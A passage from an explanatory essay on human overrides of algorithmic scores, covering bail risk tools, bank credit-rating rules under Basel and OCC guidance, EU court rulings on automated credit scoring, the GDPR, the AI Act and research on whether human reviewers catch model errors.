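The algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does, so it makes fewer mistakes when both release 80 people. But at the stricter threshold its designers set, it makes more mistakes than she does. Comparing them at the same number of releases would show that the judge should defer to the algorithm, but comparing them at the designers' threshold would show that she should not.

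The answer also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If releasing one person who misbehaves counts as much as detaining four people needlessly, the judge's total is 60 (4 × 12 + 12) and the algorithm's total at its own threshold is 45 (4 × 5 + 25), so the algorithm now has the lower total at that threshold as well. With these figures, the judge has the lower total as long as a harmful release counts for less than about 1.9 needless detentions.

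Although this doesn't prove that the threshold caused the difference between the two studies, it means a court that wants to adopt a tool should test the tool's ranking and recommendations separately. If only the recommendations do badly, the court can change the threshold and keep the scores.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites Dhami and Ayton's study of British bail decisions, which found that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately reproduce what judges did. If so, some judges who reject a formula are following a cruder one of their own. The paper still gives good reasons for judges to override a score, including errors in the data and morally relevant facts that no dataset contains.

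*Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah. Unlike the researchers in the New York study, the researchers there could see all the information that judges had when they decided. They can therefore compare judges and the algorithm on cases that looked the same to the judge, not just in the court's database. This makes it much harder to explain a judge's departure from the score by saying the judge knew something the researchers didn't.

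## Credit scores in law: rules that require their use and rules that restrict it

Judges can usually depart from a risk score without anyone tracking how those exceptions turn out, but banks have less freedom. Supervisors expect a bank with a rating model to use it, and many also expect the bank to track the cases in which staff overrule the model. European data protection law restricts decisions based on a score alone and often gives the person affected a right to human review. A bank in the EU may have to rely on the same loan officer to satisfy both sets of rules.

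### Why a bank has to use its own ratings

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* is part of an international standard that countries write into their own laws. It lets an approved bank calculate the capital it needs from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. Capital is expensive, so the bank gains if its estimates are too low.

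The use test is meant to counter that temptation. The bank's ratings must play an "essential role" in approving credit, managing risk and allocating capital internally. Supervisors don't accept a rating system that exists only to calculate the capital requirement. A bank must also have used a broadly suitable system for three years before it qualifies.

Suppose a €100,000 loan has a 4% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank would lose 45% of the money if it did. The expected loss is €1,800. If the model estimates the chance at 2%, the expected loss appears to be €900. A bank that used the low figure only to calculate the capital its supervisor requires would hold less capital and lose nothing from the error. If it also sets interest rates from that figure, it undercharges this borrower by €900 a year and undercharges every similar borrower too, which gives managers their own reason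 to correct the model.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Credit risk* (2026) gives this reasoning in its guidance on the test. It also says that ratings can play an essential role without being the only or even the main factor, and that a bank may have good reasons to use different figures internally, such as accounting rules that require them. But if a bank does not use its ratings in an area such as credit approval or pricing, the supervisor may ask why or start to doubt the ratings.

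A bank's use of a model shows that its managers trust it, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than a record of correct forecasts. Zillow's managers also expressed confidence in their estimates. The guidance therefore treats the test as a supplement to validation, in which the bank compares forecasts with outcomes.

The international standard requires staff to consider relevant facts outside the model, on the grounds that a model uses only part of the available information and that relying on it mechanically causes errors of its own. The bank must have written guidance on how to combine these facts with the model's rating. It must also identify who may approve overrides of a rating and track separately how the loans with overridden ratings perform. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which turns the standard into law, also requires banks to analyse the results of each person responsible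 for overrides.

Overriding a rating is different from refusing a loan. If an analyst moves a company from one risk grade to another, the bank's capital requirement changes. If she keeps the grade but refuses the loan because the bank already lends too much to the company's industry, she has not overridden the model's rating.

### How American examiners counted overrides

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gave the most detailed instructions on overrides in its 1997 bulletin *Credit Scoring Models*. It sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows management's special rule for certain applications. An informational override uses a fact the model lacks, such as large deposits the applicant keeps at the bank. An intuitive override rests on "gut feeling". The OCC told banks to count each kind and measure how the loans performed,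 much like the record of exceptions that Meehl had wanted from clinicians.

The bulletin also defined two rates:

high-side override rate = refusals above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above the cutoff

low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below the cutoff

Some banks had a band of scores instead of a single cutoff. They sent applicants within the band to an analyst and left these cases out of their override counts. The OCC thought this was wrong and told them to use the top of the band as the cutoff. The table uses the OCC's example of a band from 190 to 210, with invented numbers of applicants.

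| Score | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Above 210 | 600 | 570 |
| 190 to 210 | 200 | 120 |
| Below 190 | 200 | 10 |

The high-side rate is 5% by either method (30 ÷ 600). The low-side rate is 5% by the bank's method (10 ÷ 200) but 32.5% by the OCC's (130 ÷ 400), although the analysts did the same work in both cases. The OCC wanted the borderline cases included because they show how well the score works for marginal applicants. But its method counts the analysts' ordinary decisions as departures from the model, even though the bank set up the band so that analysts would make those decisions.

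The OCC told banks to set maximum override rates and warned that too many overrides would defeat the purpose of having a model, but it didn't specify a maximum. BankersOnline, a compliance website, told a reader that the "word on the street" was a limit of 10%, though that figure wasn't in the examination procedures. Such a limit doesn't take into account whether the overrides are good decisions.

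Banks were to end overrides as soon as possible if they couldn't show that they were effective. This is a fair demand for loans approved below the cutoff, provided the bank judges them by their profit rather than by whether they default more often than ordinary loans. Suppose such loans default 8% of the time and ordinary ones 3%. A bank that earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $9,000 on a bad one still makes an average of $200 on each loan at 8%, so it should keep making them.

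The demand is almost impossible to meet when an officer refuses an applicant who scored above the cutoff. The bank observes repayment only on loans it makes (the problem of selective labels), so it has no record that could prove the officer right.

### Overrides and discrimination

American law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reasoned that a bank that decides by score alone doesn't treat like cases differently, because applicants with different scores are not in the same position. If staff can override the score, examiners can compare a white applicant whom an officer approved despite a low score with Black applicants whom the bank refused at about the same score.

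Favouritism is easier to hide in a few exceptions than in a formula that applies to everybody, so exceptions are a sensible place to look for it. But an OCC official quoted in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* accepted that a bank might override scores to expand one type of lending, as long as it did so evenly.

A cautious bank still has an incentive to allow fewer exceptions, because each one can become evidence against it. Refusing every exception doesn't make the bank's lending fair, because the score itself may put some groups at a disadvantage. In the bulletin, the OCC recognised this as a separate legal problem but was lenient about it. It would accept an input that was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection with creditworthiness.

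### The price of an exception

These rules have good reasons behind them. The car underwriters described earlier used their discretion to win commissions, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study made worse predictions when they overrode the algorithm. A bank has to check its overrides to tell which ones are useful and which are favours.

Checking has a cost, though, and the bank pays it only when someone departs from the score. Take the same bank, which breaks even at a 10% chance of default. Its expected profit on a loan with a chance *p* of default is

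$1,000 × (1 − p) − $9,000 × p = $1,000 − $10,000p

Suppose writing up an override, getting a second signature and tracking the loan cost $150 in total. An override is then profitable only if *p* is below 8.5%. An officer who learns something that lowers an applicant's estimated risk from 12% to 7% should still go ahead. If the new fact lowers the estimate only to 9%, the loan would be profitable, but the profit wouldn't cover the $150. On these figures the paperwork does fairly little harm, and it screens out overrides made for weak reasons.

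The officer's own calculation may be much less favourable. She doesn't receive the $300 the bank expects to make at 7%. If the borrower defaults, the loan appears in a report on her overrides, whereas a default on a loan the model approved counts against the model. Albright's idea of reputational cover for judges would apply here too, and the warranty relief that came with an automated approval gave American mortgage lenders a contractual version of it.

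Reports on individual officers are also hard to interpret. Suppose two officers each make 40 exceptions a year, and the first officer's borrowers default 7% of the time while the second's default 12% of the time. The first can expect about three defaults a year and the second about five. In any one year, either could easily have the other's total, so a manager who removed the right to override after a bad year would often remove it from the wrong person.

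### When frequent overrides are the model's fault

A high override rate may also mean that the model is out of date. The 1997 bulletin described a model under which the number of good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200 had fallen from 60 to 30. The model was still valid by the usual test, because higher scores still meant safer customers, but the share of bad accounts at that score had nearly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. Staff who noticed the change first would refuse more people above the cutoff, and a strict limit on overrides would discourage them from giving the bank this warning. Raising the cutoff would be the better response.

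By 2011 supervisors had adopted this interpretation. The OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve said in guidance that overrides indicate some limitation in a model, and that the model probably needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently improve results. Banks still had to record the reasons for overrides and track the results, but a high override rate was now a reason to question the model as well as the staff.

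In April 2026 the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew both documents, and American bank supervisors issued shorter joint guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still advises banks to compare a model's output with real outcomes and to watch for declining performance, but its passages on validation and monitoring don't mention overrides. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

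Two years earlier, the FDIC (2024), which insures bank deposits, had told examiners in a manual to expect banks to review how overrides performed. The change makes it easier for American banks to grant exceptions and removes the pressure of an unofficial quota. It also weakens the reason to keep the records that show whether exceptions work. Supervisors could have removed the quota pressure while still giving banks a reason to keep those records. Fair-lending law still applies, so banks that compare applicants' treatment to comply with it will need some of the same data.

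### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

While supervisors were asking banks to rely on credit scores, a German borrower challenged that reliance in court. A bank had refused her a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit reference agency. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, she asked the agency to erase data about her and to explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

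Her claim depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where national or EU law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

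The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and the borrower, known in the case as OQ, sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether SCHUFA was making automated decisions. The Court of Justice answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023).

The judges considered each part of Article 22 in turn. The processing was automated, because SCHUFA's computers produced the score without human involvement. The effect on OQ was serious, because she didn't get the loan. It was harder to decide whether a score that one company sends to another is a "decision". The court read the word broadly, relying on the Wiesbaden court's account that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when they receive a low score.

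The court also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The borrower could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but it could reply that it had decided nothing. The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored.

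The court also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so a company needs an exception even if no customer complains (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). It sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on credit scoring provides such an exception (Michalsons).

### How strong is "strongly"?

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave. The same score from the same agency could count as a decision when it goes to one lender and as information when it goes to another, so an agency's legal duties depend on conduct it doesn't control. In the terms used for loans, the court considered which step of delegation the score had reached in practice, even though it was labeled "advice".

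The judgment sets no percentage, and a percentage would be a poor test because a decision can match a score without being based on it. Suppose two banks each refuse 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. The first looks only at the score. At the second, analysts study every applicant's income and accounts, and usually agree with the score because people with low scores tend to have weak finances.

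To tell the banks apart, a court could compare how they treated applicants whose other evidence contradicted the score. Suppose each bank had 100 applicants with low scores but strong accounts. If the first bank refused 98 of them and the second refused 40, only the first would appear to be drawing strongly on the score. A regulator with access to the banks' files could make this comparison, but few borrowers could.

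The ruling and the use test can coexist. The use test concerns a bank's own ratings, requires only that they play an essential role, and requires staff to consider what the model leaves out. Article 22 doesn't forbid accurate scores or even fully automatic lending, as long as an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. The conflict is in the reviewer's incentives, because data protection law relies on a person who is willing to change the result, while the bank may keep a record of each time she does.

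### What a refused customer can learn

The court returned to the subject in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her, for an explanation, and it withheld information partly on the grounds of trade secrecy.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges ruled that a person in her position is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that something is a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

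Suppose a credit agency gives a woman a score of 480 and tells her it would have been 520 without a missed payment in March. If she never missed that payment, she knows what to dispute; otherwise, she knows why she scored badly. She still can't tell whether 520 would have got her the phone contract, because the phone company chose the threshold. An explanation of one score also can't show that the model predicts well.

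Regulators have begun to enforce these rights. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining its automated refusals to customers who had applied for credit cards and had good credit records.

### Loosening the rules

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing that wording with a list of conditions under which companies may make such decisions. More importantly, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. At present a borrower can argue that automation is convenient for the bank but not necessary, because bank staff can approve loans without it, and the new wording would defeat that argument. People would keep their rights to human intervention and to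 contest the result.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has already gone further by lifting the general restriction in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds if they tell people about it, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. The tighter limits still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act also says that a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a lender whose clerk clicks "approve" on every file would still be covered by the rules.

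The European rule requires a lender to justify automating a decision before doing so, while the British rule lets the lender go ahead and leaves it to the refused borrower to object. The British approach works for people who know they have been scored and have time to argue, but it helps less when customers assume the computer is right and go elsewhere.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the scoring system itself, not just the decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act classes credit scoring, but not fraud detection, as high-risk, which brings requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A bank could therefore have to arrange human oversight for a model that scores loan applications but not, under the high-risk rules, for one that blocks card payments. The GDPR can still apply to both.

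Under Article 14 of the Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses. The bank that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

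These conditions are reasonable. Authority is an important one, and an officer who needs three signatures to reverse a score has little of it. But the Act doesn't set how many of a model's errors an overseer should catch, and knowing about a bias may not be enough to overcome it. A bank could train all its reviewers and document the training without ever measuring whether they correct wrong refusals.

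The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Until then, European borrowers depend mostly on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

### Testing the human reviewer

All these laws rely to some extent on a person who can correct the machine. *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, on how well this works. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals from Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

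The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

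This kind of discrimination is hard to see in a single file, so it isn't surprising that reviewers missed it. Suppose a model takes 20 points off every woman's score, and a woman scores 490 when the cutoff is 500. The loan officer can see that she narrowly failed, but not that a man with the same record would have scored 510. Someone who ran 1,000 files through the model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, would find the deduction within an hour. The experiment is good evidence against relying on individual reviewers to catch unequal treatment, and it suggests that testing the whole system would work better.

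The experiment is weaker evidence against review in general. Under the GDPR, a person often reviews a decision because a customer has objected, and the customer can provide information the model lacked, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The participants in the experiment also had no real borrower waiting and no manager counting their exceptions. Those pressures could make reviewers more or less careful.

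### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, had made a broader case against human oversight before this experiment. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for it. He argued first that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, since they defer to bad advice, reject good advice and often can't tell the difference.

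Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes matters worse. It lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend, because officials can answer every objection by saying that a human makes the final decision. When the tool does harm, the employee who was supposed to catch the error takes the blame instead of the people who bought or designed the tool. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the task and that any proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

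This criticism is hard to dispute where an agency cites reviewers it has never tested as a safeguard. It is less clear that the laws described here deserve all of it, since they don't rely on reviewers alone. The AI Act also requires accuracy and documentation, and bank supervisors require validation. The public approval Green proposes would also be an odd fit for a private bank, where supervisors are the nearest equivalent.

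Other scholars accept his evidence but think oversight can be repaired. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that the law should assume overseers will fail and design institutions accordingly, as democracies do with officials who hold power. He distinguishes people who help make a decision from people who correct it afterwards, since the two need different support. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system, control over her own conduct and suitable intentions. A loan officer whose overrides count against her may understand the system well enough and still lack suitable intentions.

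Green's burden of proof also has a drawback. An agency that drops a model because it can't prove its reviewers are effective returns to its old way of deciding, which may never have been tested either. Amsterdam was in roughly that position when it abandoned its welfare model. The burden would be fairer if it also applied to the old practice.

A bank could test its reviewers cheaply. Suppose it has them check 1,000 past decisions, 20 of which it knows are wrong, without telling them which, and they correct 12 of the 20 mistakes. If they also reverse 30 of the 980 correct decisions, there are now 38 wrong decisions instead of 20, and the review has done harm unless the mistakes it fixed were much more serious than those it introduced. If they reverse only five correct decisions, the total falls to 13.
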